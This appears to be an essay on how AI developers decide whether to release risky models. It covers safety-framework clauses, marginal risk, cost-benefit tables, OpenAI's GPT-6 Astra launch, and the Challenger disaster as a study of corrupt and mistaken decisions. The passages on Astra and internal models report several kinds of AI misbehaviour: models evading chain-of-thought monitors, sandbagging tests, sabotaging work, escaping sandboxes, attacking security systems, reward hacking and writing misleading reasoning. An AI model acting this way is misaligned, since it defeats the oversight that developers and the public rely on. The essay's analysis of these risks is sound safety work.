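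The essay also offers the less drastic option of spending the whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out. The company would keep its researchers and could study existing models, or negotiate access to its rivals' newest ones. Anthropic's roughly $237 billion in cash would fund $10 billion of research a year for about 24 years. However, it has commitments of $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, so it would first have to cancel contracts, rent out computers or keep selling products. The plan would have been much easier before Anthropic signed those contracts.

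Some commenters propose that the company stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones it has. This would preserve its income and staff for a while, and show directly how much a careful developer needs to be at the frontier. The income might shrink quickly as rivals improved. But a company could try this for six months and learn something, while a closure would be hard to reverse.

### What a developer would have to state in advance

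Some people think a careful company should close under certain conditions, but that those conditions don't hold now. The essay raises the question of how anyone will know when they do. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. A more useful promise would name the findings that would change Amodei's mind, such as a model continuing to sabotage its own safety tests after two attempts to retrain it.

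A developer should also set some limits that apply whatever its rivals do. Anthropic still has a few, including a promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do. For other dangers, it could cap the total risk it adds in a year, so that it doesn't approve ten small compromises one by one without counting their combined risk.

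A developer that says a delay would threaten its survival needs to say how long a delay it could survive. It could publish that figure in months and promise not to sign contracts that would reduce it below, say, six. If it later claimed that it couldn't wait three months, either the claim would be false or the developer would have broken its promise.

To justify a risky release by its need to stay in business, a careful developer would have to let someone check whether its presence helps. It could predict, for example, that at least two rivals will adopt a certain safeguard within a year, and ask an outside body to judge the result. If such predictions kept failing, the developer could no longer use its good influence to excuse the release. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts think Anthropic's current structure gives it wide leeway in measuring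 its benefit to society.

Karnofsky's point about revision still holds, because some of these limits will turn out to be mistaken. A company could give six months' notice before it weakens a rule and keep applying the old rule to any model already in training. It could then correct a bad rule, but not in time to release the model the rule was blocking.

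## Choosing between a flawed product and none

A company with a defective system often argues that people are better off with it than with nothing. This can be true of a mediocre medical chatbot if the user lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor. But other users could phone a nurse, try a rival's chatbot or wait a few months for a better version, and for them the release should be compared with those options.

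### Now or later

In a hypothetical case, a flawed product gives the public a net benefit (good minus harm) of 300 a year. A safe version would give 480 a year but needs another six months of work. A rival's product gives 150 a year, and having no product gives 0. These numbers exclude the company's profits.

| What the company does | Net benefit, first year | Net benefit, first two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
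| Releases the flawed product and never repairs it | 300 | 600 |
| Waits six months, and users have nothing meanwhile | 240 | 720 |
| Waits six months, and a rival serves users meanwhile | 315 | 795 |
| Releases now and switches to the safe version after six months | 390 | 870 |

Waiting gives users half a year of the safe version, worth 240, plus another 75 if a rival serves them in the meantime. Releasing the flawed product and leaving it alone is worth 300 over the first year. That is better than waiting if users would have nothing in the meantime, but worse if they would use the rival's product. The company can truthfully say "300 against 0" in either case, but this shows only that the flawed product is better than never having any product.

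Over two years, waiting is better than releasing the product unrepaired, with or without a rival. Waiting becomes the better choice after 16 months if users have no product in the meantime, and after 11 months if they have the rival's. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's results may therefore prefer a release that looks bad over a longer period.

Releasing now and repairing the product later gives the best result in the table, but only if the repair arrives. Every month with the flawed product instead of the safe one costs users

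(480 − 300) / 12 = 15.

If they wait six months with nothing, they lose 240, which equals 16 months of that monthly loss. They lose only 165, or 11 months' worth, if they can use the rival's product while they wait. So a company that releases now has to finish the repair within 16 months, or within 11 if there is a rival, to do better than waiting.

A six-month estimate for repairs is also less believable once the product is on sale. The company no longer has to finish the safe version before it earns any money, and the engineers who were going to repair the product may have to build new features instead. Uber put a second operator back in its test cars only after one of the cars had killed someone.

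### What the sums leave out

A net benefit of 300 could consist of 500 in benefits to customers and 200 in harm to strangers, or 310 in benefits and 10 in harm. The difference would matter a great deal to the strangers, who didn't agree to the risk. A buggy coding tool for volunteers who know about the bugs is much easier to defend than a system that helps criminals attack other people.

A repair also doesn't undo the harm that came before it. The table leaves out one benefit of waiting. Six more months of tests may show that the defect is worse than anyone thought, and the company could then change its plans, which it couldn't do if it had already published downloadable weights.

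Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the flawed product also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing harm worth 1,000,000, its expected value falls by 1,000, from 300 to −700. Two people who agree on every other number could still disagree about the release if one of them thinks the chance is one in a million.

These estimates usually come from the company selling the product, which knows it best and wants to launch it. Suppose the company estimated the harm at 200 but missed half of it. The real harm would be 400 and the net benefit 100, less than the rival's 150. The company can also make its medical chatbot look better by comparing it with no medical advice at all. Someone could check that baseline fairly easily by asking the first thousand users what they would have done without the chatbot.

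### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. If criminals can already use a rival's model to break into hospital networks, a second model with the same ability probably leads to few extra break-ins. Anthropic made a similar argument about the jailbreak of Fable 5, when it showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The argument works when a criminal could use one system in place of another, but it works badly for harms that add up. A chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself does so regardless of what other chatbots do. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping its controls in a given year, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent. The second company has nearly doubled the risk, although it could say that its model is no worse than the first.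 Criminals may also combine two systems that each refuse a different part of the job.

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival has released. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the version whose Critical threshold it applied to Astra, allows this under several conditions. OpenAI must announce any change, judge that it adds little risk, and "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released or developed a system without comparable safeguards. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to prove it. The stated purpose of this last condition is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared.

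A rival's conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke its clause on relaxing safeguards. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other evidence. Only that clause requires OpenAI to announce a change, so a careless rival could make the group more lenient without the public hearing of it.

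Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI measures a model's danger against a fixed baseline. A model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so other companies' releases don't affect the rating. But OpenAI can still lower the protection it requires as the world gets more dangerous.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to meet Californian and European law, has no such clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless added safeguards reduce that risk enough. It also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and its assessments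 can draw on "insights from other deployed models", so a rival's release might still influence that decision.

### How companies can lower the baseline for one another

A company acting alone under such a clause might do little damage. The trouble starts when several do it. Imagine that one careless developer's model leads to 100 serious attacks a year. Ten other companies then relax their safeguards one after another, and each is satisfied because it adds only 5 per cent to the current total. After all ten have done so, the number of attacks is

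100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163.

No company has added more than 5 per cent, but each measured its increase against a baseline that the others had already raised. OpenAI's text does not say how large an increase would be meaningful. A limit on the total, or a baseline fixed at the original 100, would prevent this build-up.

Companies can also keep each other's safeguards weak after the original excuse has gone. Suppose companies A and B both weakened their filters because criminals were already using a careless developer's model, and that developer then goes out of business. If only one company restores its filter, the criminals will use the other's model. Each company can therefore say truthfully that its own weak filter makes almost no difference, even though all the attacks now depend on their two models.

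OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would help here. A and B can't each be stricter than the other, so if both adopted the condition, at least one would have to restore its filter. The other could then no longer cite its rival's missing filter to justify dropping its own. But A might refuse more requests while B catches more criminals afterwards, so each could sincerely believe it was the stricter one.

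The alternative is a common standard, which OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human abilities, and would show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Developers would place models on a common scale partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

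OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules. Its 2025 clause can let OpenAI weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless, whereas a common limit would require the rival to improve. A common limit is clearly better for the public if rivals sign up and someone checks that they comply. If only OpenAI observed the limit, it would still have the problem it has now.

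### The All or Nothing Problem

A company usually has no duty to release anything, but it doesn't follow that people should be grateful for a product that lacks a cheap safeguard. A puzzle in moral philosophy helps to show why.

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton considers cases in which the same great sacrifice would let someone do either some good or much more good. Suppose two children will die unless a bystander helps. She can save one or both, but either way she will lose her arms. Most people would say that she may save neither, because nobody has to give up their arms for a stranger. Most would also say that it is wrong to save only one, because saving the other requires no further sacrifice. But if saving neither is allowed and saving one is wrong, it seems that a bystander who isn't going to save both should let both die, which is very hard to believe.

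Horton answers that the bystander may do nothing only because helping would mean losing her arms. If she is willing to lose them, she no longer has that excuse and ought to save both children. In *Farewell to arms?*, Edward objects to this answer and questions a principle behind the puzzle that Horton thinks is beyond dispute. Another reply is that permission can be conditional. On this view, saving only one child is still wrong, but given that she won't save both, she may do the next best thing.

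The puzzle also arises for a company that is free not to release a chatbot but could add a useful filter if it did. Suppose the launch costs $50 million and the filter $1 million. Horton's answer fits this case well. A company willing to spend $50 million on a launch can't plausibly call another million too great a sacrifice, so it should release the chatbot with the filter.

The answer is less clear if the company refuses to pay for the filter. Saving one child doesn't hurt anybody, but releasing the chatbot without its filter may hurt people who would have been fine if the company had done nothing. A driver doesn't have to offer anyone a lift, but if she does, she shouldn't drive with brakes she could have fixed for $50. Pedestrians would rightly prefer that she stay home than drive with those brakes. So when the harm falls mainly on strangers, it is not absurd to prefer no product to the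 flawed one.

Withholding a flawed product is absurd when the only people at risk are people it helps. Suppose a crude translation app for refugees sometimes gets a medical word wrong, and the company won't pay for a better dictionary. Withholding the app would punish the refugees for the company's stinginess. The company is wrong not to provide the dictionary, but given that it won't, releasing the app seems right because the refugees are still better off with it.

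A company could abuse the conditional answer by announcing that it will never pay for a safeguard and then presenting the flawed product as the next best option. But the company is choosing not to pay, so it can't treat its refusal as a fixed fact. A regulator, however, can't be sure the company will give in, so it should ask whether the company would really give up the product rather than pay for the safeguard.

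Suppose the company would make a profit of $20 million on the chatbot without the filter and $19 million with it. If the regulator bans the unfiltered version, the company will add the filter, because $19 million is better than nothing. But if the filter cost $25 million, the company would lose $5 million by releasing the chatbot with it, so it would drop the chatbot instead. The public would then lose the net benefit of the flawed version. A rule of "with the safeguard or not at all" therefore works well for affordable safeguards but needs more thought for expensive ones.

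Companies have good reason to exaggerate how much a safeguard costs, but the safeguards they already pay for are some evidence of what they can afford. For example, OpenAI accepted the extra computing cost of its new monitoring, which makes it harder for a rival of similar size to claim it can't afford such monitoring.

### When there is another option

In most real cases, the company has options between a full release and no release. It can wait, leave out the dangerous functions, or start with a small group of vetted users.

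Suppose the flawed product with 500 in benefits and 200 in harm a year could also be offered in a version for vetted users, with 200 in benefits and 20 in harm a year. If the company offers this version for six months and then gives everyone the safe one, the first-year total is 90 + 240 = 330. That is better than an unrepaired release (300) or waiting (240 or 315), but worse than releasing to everyone and repairing the product on time (390). However, the vetted release does only 10 in harm during the first six months, compared with 100 for the full release, and a late repair would do much less harm.

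A delay helps only if the company uses the time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued in August that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom thought how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

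Limiting a product's functions works when the useful ones don't depend on the dangerous ones. A travel assistant, for example, doesn't need the ability to attack a bank. In cybersecurity the two are hard to separate, because a model that can find a flaw for a company's engineers to repair can find the same flaw for a thief. Vetting users can help, but small organisations that can't get through the vetting, such as a village clinic, may need the protection most.

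Sometimes none of these options is available. The developer may not know how to make a safer version, or users may face an emergency and be unable to wait six months. But a company that says people must choose between its product today and nothing should at least explain why it can't offer something in between.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used all three of these intermediate options for GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, according to its September 1 post *Path to Astra*. On September 3, it released the model first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity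 functions to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that ordinary users could have Astra review their code for security but couldn't have it write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

OpenAI's expert-led tests gave good reason to restrict these functions. Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. In another test, it discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

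OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That cut the share that got through by about four-fifths, to 8.5 per cent. There are other safeguards besides refusals, so a request that gets through does not necessarily lead to a successful attack. But someone who can try repeatedly still has many chances to get past the refusals.

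OpenAI warned that its restrictions would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It later found another way to sell some of the restricted capabilities. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a separate cybersecurity product, on November 5. Holding back a function for two months may therefore cost a company less than it first appears, particularly if customers will pay extra for it later.

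Limiting the cyber functions did much less to address a second problem, the difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning. Like other reasoning models, Astra writes out some of its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI's automatic monitors read this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than Sol, because it has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

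This matters for any long task the model does on its own, not only for hacking. OpenAI added monitoring, which takes considerable computing power, to all external uses in which Astra operates tools. But the monitors rely partly on the model's reasoning, which has become less informative.

OpenAI's main defence is that Astra behaves better, so there is less to catch. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, the drop could also mean that the monitor missed more. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80 per cent, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40 per cent.

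Tests of a model's behaviour are more convincing on this point. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its safeguards off, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra could have recognised the trap and behaved well only for the test, but it could not have improved its result merely by hiding its reasoning.

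Outside researchers had objected before the launch. Reports suggested that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, which moves some of a model's reasoning from readable text into internal calculations. Rediff quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as calling this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". That investigation had relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning. Greenblatt asked OpenAI to publish more about the design and to let independent researchers assess its effect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that if the reports were true, OpenAI had crossed one of the industry's few red lines.

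OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused and that the change in design was more limited than some people thought. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to causes that did not depend on the design. If he is right, a few more weeks of delay would not have made Astra easy to monitor, but could have given outsiders time to study how bad the problem was.

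Without Astra, customers would still have had Sol, which OpenAI already sold, and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had just launched. In tests, Astra was more capable and better behaved than Sol. It was also harder to misuse, but harder to monitor. Someone who mainly fears criminals has some reason to prefer Astra with its restrictions, while keeping Sol could be a reasonable choice for someone more worried that models will learn to deceive their makers, because Sol's misbehaviour is easier to see. The published tests don't show which danger is larger.

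The order of the rollout also mattered less than it might have because the first stage lasted only a few days. A few days can reveal that a filter is broken, but not whether a model occasionally sabotages month-long projects. Outside researchers could have used a longer first stage to examine the monitoring problem while the Daybreak organisations got much of the benefit for cyber defence.

It is also hard to tell how strictly OpenAI applied its own rule. The 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On September 1 it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI may have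 set a standard and then checked Astra against it, or it may have built the best safeguards it could and treated those as the standard. OpenAI decided it needed more time for Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By November, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop releasing the most powerful models altogether. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their products and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people proposed using future frontier models only internally, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

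The sources gave two main technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, which can include getting around safety rules. The most advanced models also showed less of their reasoning, and some reportedly wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the monitors. Employees who knew about these models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Because the sources are unnamed, outsiders can't tell how many employees agree with them or how much each source has seen. Two dozen people are enough to show the debate is real, but the two companies employ thousands. However, OpenAI's own findings about Astra make the claim about hidden reasoning more believable.

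Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how Anthropic uses its own models. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

Anthropic's reply is correct, though it is convenient for a company that sells access to models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

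In some ways a model can do more damage inside the company that built it than outside. Employees may give it access that no customer could, including to source code, training systems and the safeguards for the next model, and may use it to build that next model faster. If the company doesn't release the model, the public has fewer chances to discover its faults, and rivals may not know how far ahead the company is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that uncertainty can make rivals less willing to slow down.

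Internal use still has advantages. It keeps the model away from criminals, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which models operate tools, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environments, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. These measures directly address the Hugging Face problem, though OpenAI has had them for only a few months.

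The companies could also share what a model produces without sharing the model. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. Checking is less reliable for a million lines of code, where a deceptive model could hide a flaw that reviewers miss. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a related proposal to offer limited applications for businesses, science and mathematics instead of the models' full abilities.

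Either arrangement would leave a great deal of power with the company. If its own staff can use a much better model than anyone else can, they could gain an advantage in business, research or politics that no customer can buy. A hospital that needs the model would have to ask the company to run it, and the company could decide which hospitals to help first.

Once a company has trained a dangerous model, the model exists even if the company withholds it from the public. The company can store the weights securely and leave them unused, but after spending billions of dollars on training, it will be under pressure to use the model. It has more freedom before training starts, when it can still postpone the work, as Anthropic did in November.

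## Sincere, mistaken and corrupt decisions

Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026 and gave safety as the reason. The company was also short of computers, and postponing a training run can free some for paying customers. Two outsiders could agree on both facts but disagree about which reason motivated the people who made the decision, and therefore about whether it was sincere.

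### What makes a decision sincere

A decision is sincere if the deciders acted for the safety reason they gave, and so would have decided differently had the safety evidence been different. Suppose a company launches a chatbot and says its tests found it safe enough. The decision was sincere if worse results would have stopped the launch, but not if the company would have launched anyway.

The imagined change in the evidence has to be realistic, because almost any company would cancel a launch that was certain to bankrupt it. A realistic change can usually be found in the company's own explanation. For example, a company might say it launched because its chatbot gave dangerous advice in fewer than 1 per cent of tests. If, at 2 per cent, it would have raised the limit to 3 per cent and kept the launch date, the limit was not its reason for launching.

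A sincere decision can still be terrible. Suppose a founder tries her medical chatbot on ten friends, finds nothing wrong and releases it to a million patients. She may be sincere about safety, and she would have stopped if one friend had received bad advice. But she is being reckless, because ten conversations have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing an error that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

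A selfish decision can also be safe. If a company installs a filter only because its insurer offers a discount, the filter protects users as well as one installed out of concern for them, though the company may remove it when the discount ends.

### When safety and profit agree

Suppose a company keeps its model's weights private. It says that criminals could misuse them, and it also earns more by charging for access. Either reason alone would have been enough. The counterfactual test gives an odd result here. The company would have kept even harmless weights private for the money, so the safety evidence didn't change its decision, but the company may still care about misuse as much as it claims.

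When a company withholds model weights for both safety and profit, its mixed motive is sincere if it would have withheld dangerous weights and published harmless ones even when both choices were equally profitable. Safety would then have been a sufficient reason by itself, though the company still shouldn't claim that it was the only one.

This kind of sincerity comes in degrees. Two companies might both withhold dangerous weights today, when doing so is profitable, but one would still withhold them at a cost of $50 million, while the other would publish them to gain $1 million. In Anthropic's case, the question is whether it would have postponed the training even if that had left thousands of computers idle.

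### Between sincere and corrupt

An honest error is a sincere decision based on a mistake that the decision-makers made despite taking reasonable care to find the truth.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants, without noticing it. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the habit as a difference between two questions. People ask of a welcome claim whether they *can* believe it, and of an unwelcome one whether they *must*. An executive who wants to launch may therefore accept a good test result at once and ask for a repeat of every bad one. Each request sounds like good science. But suppose a dangerous model passes a noisy test 30 per cent of the time. If the executive allows up to three attempts and stops at the first pass, the model passes with probability

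1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

People can also come to accept warning signs gradually. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), calls this the normalisation of deviance. A group sees something unexpected, studies it and decides it is acceptable. That decision becomes the standard for judging the next surprise, which may be slightly worse.

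Institutional corruption can occur without a bribe or a broken law. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2018) uses the Keating Five as his model case. These US senators intervened with regulators for Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan owner who had given money to their campaigns. Senators need campaign money, and helping constituents is part of their job. At least some of the five did not seem to have the motives of bribe-takers, but Thompson thinks conduct like theirs can damage democracy as much as bribery does.

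In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), the law professor Lawrence Lessig describes a systematic influence that makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose. The influence is legal and perhaps even ethical by current standards. Lessig compares institutional corruption to holding a magnet near a compass. Outside testers who have to stay on good terms with an AI developer to keep their access are under this kind of influence.

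The idea applies only if the institution has a purpose worth keeping to. According to Law & Liberty's *Cleansing Our Institutions the Lessig Way*, Lessig accepts that corrupting a bad institution might be good. It is also hard to say that profit has diverted a company that never claimed any other goal. The charge is stronger against OpenAI or Anthropic, which both claim a public mission, and against a safety team at any company, because its job is to find dangers.

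A decision is corrupt in the full sense when the deciders acted for private or organisational gain instead of the stated reason, and hid or distorted that fact. *Two Concepts of Corruption* (Thompson, 2013) defines individual corruption more narrowly, as involving an exchange of favours. But an executive can corrupt a release decision alone by deleting a test result, perhaps even to save a company that he thinks the world needs. The philosopher Seumas Miller calls corruption that benefits the institution "noble cause corruption".

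This definition requires concealment or distortion. A company that announces it is launching early because it needs the money may be making a dangerous choice, but it isn't deceiving anyone about its reason. Rules can also hide a motive. If executives quietly rewrote a safety framework so that one profitable model would pass, their staff could follow it to the letter without revealing why it was changed. Mitchell (2024), in *On corrupt institutions*, judges whether an institution is corrupt by what motivates its rules.

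### One launch told five ways

A hypothetical AI system checks the doses doctors prescribe in hospitals. In its final test of 1,000 prescriptions, it approves four dangerous doses for children. The test records give those four children's weights in pounds, but the system reads them as kilograms, so it treats a 44-pound (20-kilogram) child as weighing 44 kilograms. The company launches the system unchanged. Some hospitals turn out to record weights in pounds, and within three months 30 children receive overdoses.

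In one version, the release committee asks every customer which unit of weight it uses. All answer kilograms, but two are wrong about their own emergency departments. The committee publishes the four errors and its reason for thinking they won't recur.

In another case, the committee badly wants to launch before a rival. Somebody says hospitals surely use kilograms, and everyone agrees within ten minutes. The same people had spent two weeks looking for flaws in a test that would have delayed the launch. They publish the errors too, and they believe their explanation.

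Or the committee may have gradually become used to the errors. An early model made one error, and the members studied it for a week before accepting it. Later models made two and then three, and no patient was harmed. By the time a model makes four, the errors are on a published list of known issues and nobody asks about them.

Suppose instead that the sales department pays for safety reviews, and reviewers get a bonus when a product launches on schedule. The arrangement is legal, and the company describes it in its annual report. Over the years, the reviewers have stopped asking questions that take weeks to answer, such as which units hospitals use. They report the four errors accurately and approve the launch.

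Finally, suppose a nurse emails the head of product to say that her hospital uses pounds. He will earn $2 million if the system launches by June. He deletes her email and assures the committee that every hospital uses kilograms, and the system launches.

| Version | Would worse evidence have stopped the launch? | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | Yes | Little, though the company owes the families compensation and a quick repair |
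| Motivated reasoning | Only if it was too strong to explain away | Moderate, because the members could have asked someone with no stake in the launch to judge |
| Gradual acceptance | Yes, if it had come all at once | Spread among those who accepted each step, and greatest for anyone who saw the whole series |
| Institutional corruption | Perhaps, but the reviewers had little reason to look for it | Mostly on the managers who set up the bonuses or could have ended them |
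| Corruption | No, because the head of product had it and hid it | Heavy for him, and little for the committee he deceived |

Theorists disagree about how far to blame individuals when the institution is at fault. Thompson argues that individuals have a responsibility to try to end institutional corruption, or at least to limit its harm. He contrasts this with Ferretti's view that such corruption can always be traced to somebody's culpable behaviour. Ferretti's view fits the manager who designed the bonuses, but it seems harsh on a reviewer who joined last month and has never known another system.

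The children suffer the same harm in every version, so their compensation shouldn't depend on what the committee was thinking. The motive matters more for preventing the harm from happening again. Firing the head of product removes the person who lied, but firing the reviewers would do little, since their replacements would work for the same bonuses.

### The night before Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had leaked hot gas because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it failed in the cold. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident took testimony from nearly everyone involved, so outsiders know far more about the decision to launch than about any decision to release an AI system.

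The afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the site would fall well below freezing. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had got past the seals on that flight than on any other. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

The NASA managers on the line objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule. The engineers' evidence also had a gap. Soot had passed an O-ring on a flight at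 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't quantify his concerns when NASA asked him to.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for delay. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation against launching, which Lund himself had presented. No engineer spoke in favour of launching. The Commission concluded that the managers changed their position at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer".

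Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. He testified that the managers had considered tests in which O-rings still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of them. But Thiokol already had those test results when it recommended against the launch, and the main change since then was the reaction of NASA, its customer.

Lund's testimony seems to describe motivated reasoning as he experienced it. Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the reversal until several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Five of the six joints held the next morning, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that all six would fail would have been wrong.

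The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention Thiokol's concerns, and later testified that his level of management had resolved them. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after a disaster, but if it is true, the top officials made an honest error because others had withheld the concerns from them.

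### Mistake or misconduct?

After working through the documents on the Challenger launch, Vaughan decided that NASA's managers had followed their own safety rules and that the launch was a mistake. She had expected "a typical case of misconduct", she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, because NASA needed frequent flights to bring in income and its managers seemed to have broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

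In her account, the night of the teleconference matters less than the years before it. The designers had not predicted damage to the boosters, but everyone expected some trouble from a new and reusable spacecraft. When an O-ring came back damaged, engineers looked for a local cause, fixed it and calculated that the seal had a safety margin. The next flights often came back without damage. Engineers and managers alike found each new case acceptable compared with the last. Superiors could not easily see the pattern because the shuttle had 60 million parts, and they relied on the booster team to tell them about the boosters.

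Vaughan thinks that habit also governed the teleconference. Engineers in NASA's culture had to support their arguments with numbers, and these engineers had mostly observations and a strong suspicion. After the accident, two investigators charted temperature against O-ring damage for every launch and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the data for that chart but did not think to draw it. By Vaughan's account, all but one of them left the teleconference expecting more O-ring damage but not a catastrophe.

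The Commission's record gives reasons to doubt that Vaughan's explanation is complete. She relies heavily on the managers' obedience to the rules, but some of those rules gave them a lot of freedom. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Mulloy's project placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich's knowledge. Aldrich also believed that the programme's rules required managers to report critical problems to him, and NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Vaughan could answer that the booster team no longer thought of the problem as critical, which is what gradual acceptance of the damage would produce.

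The Commission found that as the joint problems grew more serious, NASA played them down in briefings and reports, which is harder to explain. Managers may have been shortening long reports for busy superiors, as is ordinary, but if they knew they were leaving out the alarming parts, this was distortion.

Gradual acceptance also explains the earlier flights better than the final reversal. The night before the launch, the engineers saw the warning, and their company at first took their side. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy while his colleagues were off the line. McDonald said he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. Hardy, in Alabama, could believe that Thiokol had changed its mind because nobody spoke up when a NASA manager asked for dissent, but Mulloy had heard McDonald's objections.

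The most plausible reading combines the two explanations. Years of damaged O-rings had made a bad seal seem normal, and a displeased customer then led Thiokol's managers to demand a proof that nobody could give. The Commission did not find that anyone took a bribe. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that the managers had known or should have known of the danger. Failing to recognise the danger would have been careless, but knowing about it and keeping quiet would have been much closer to corruption.

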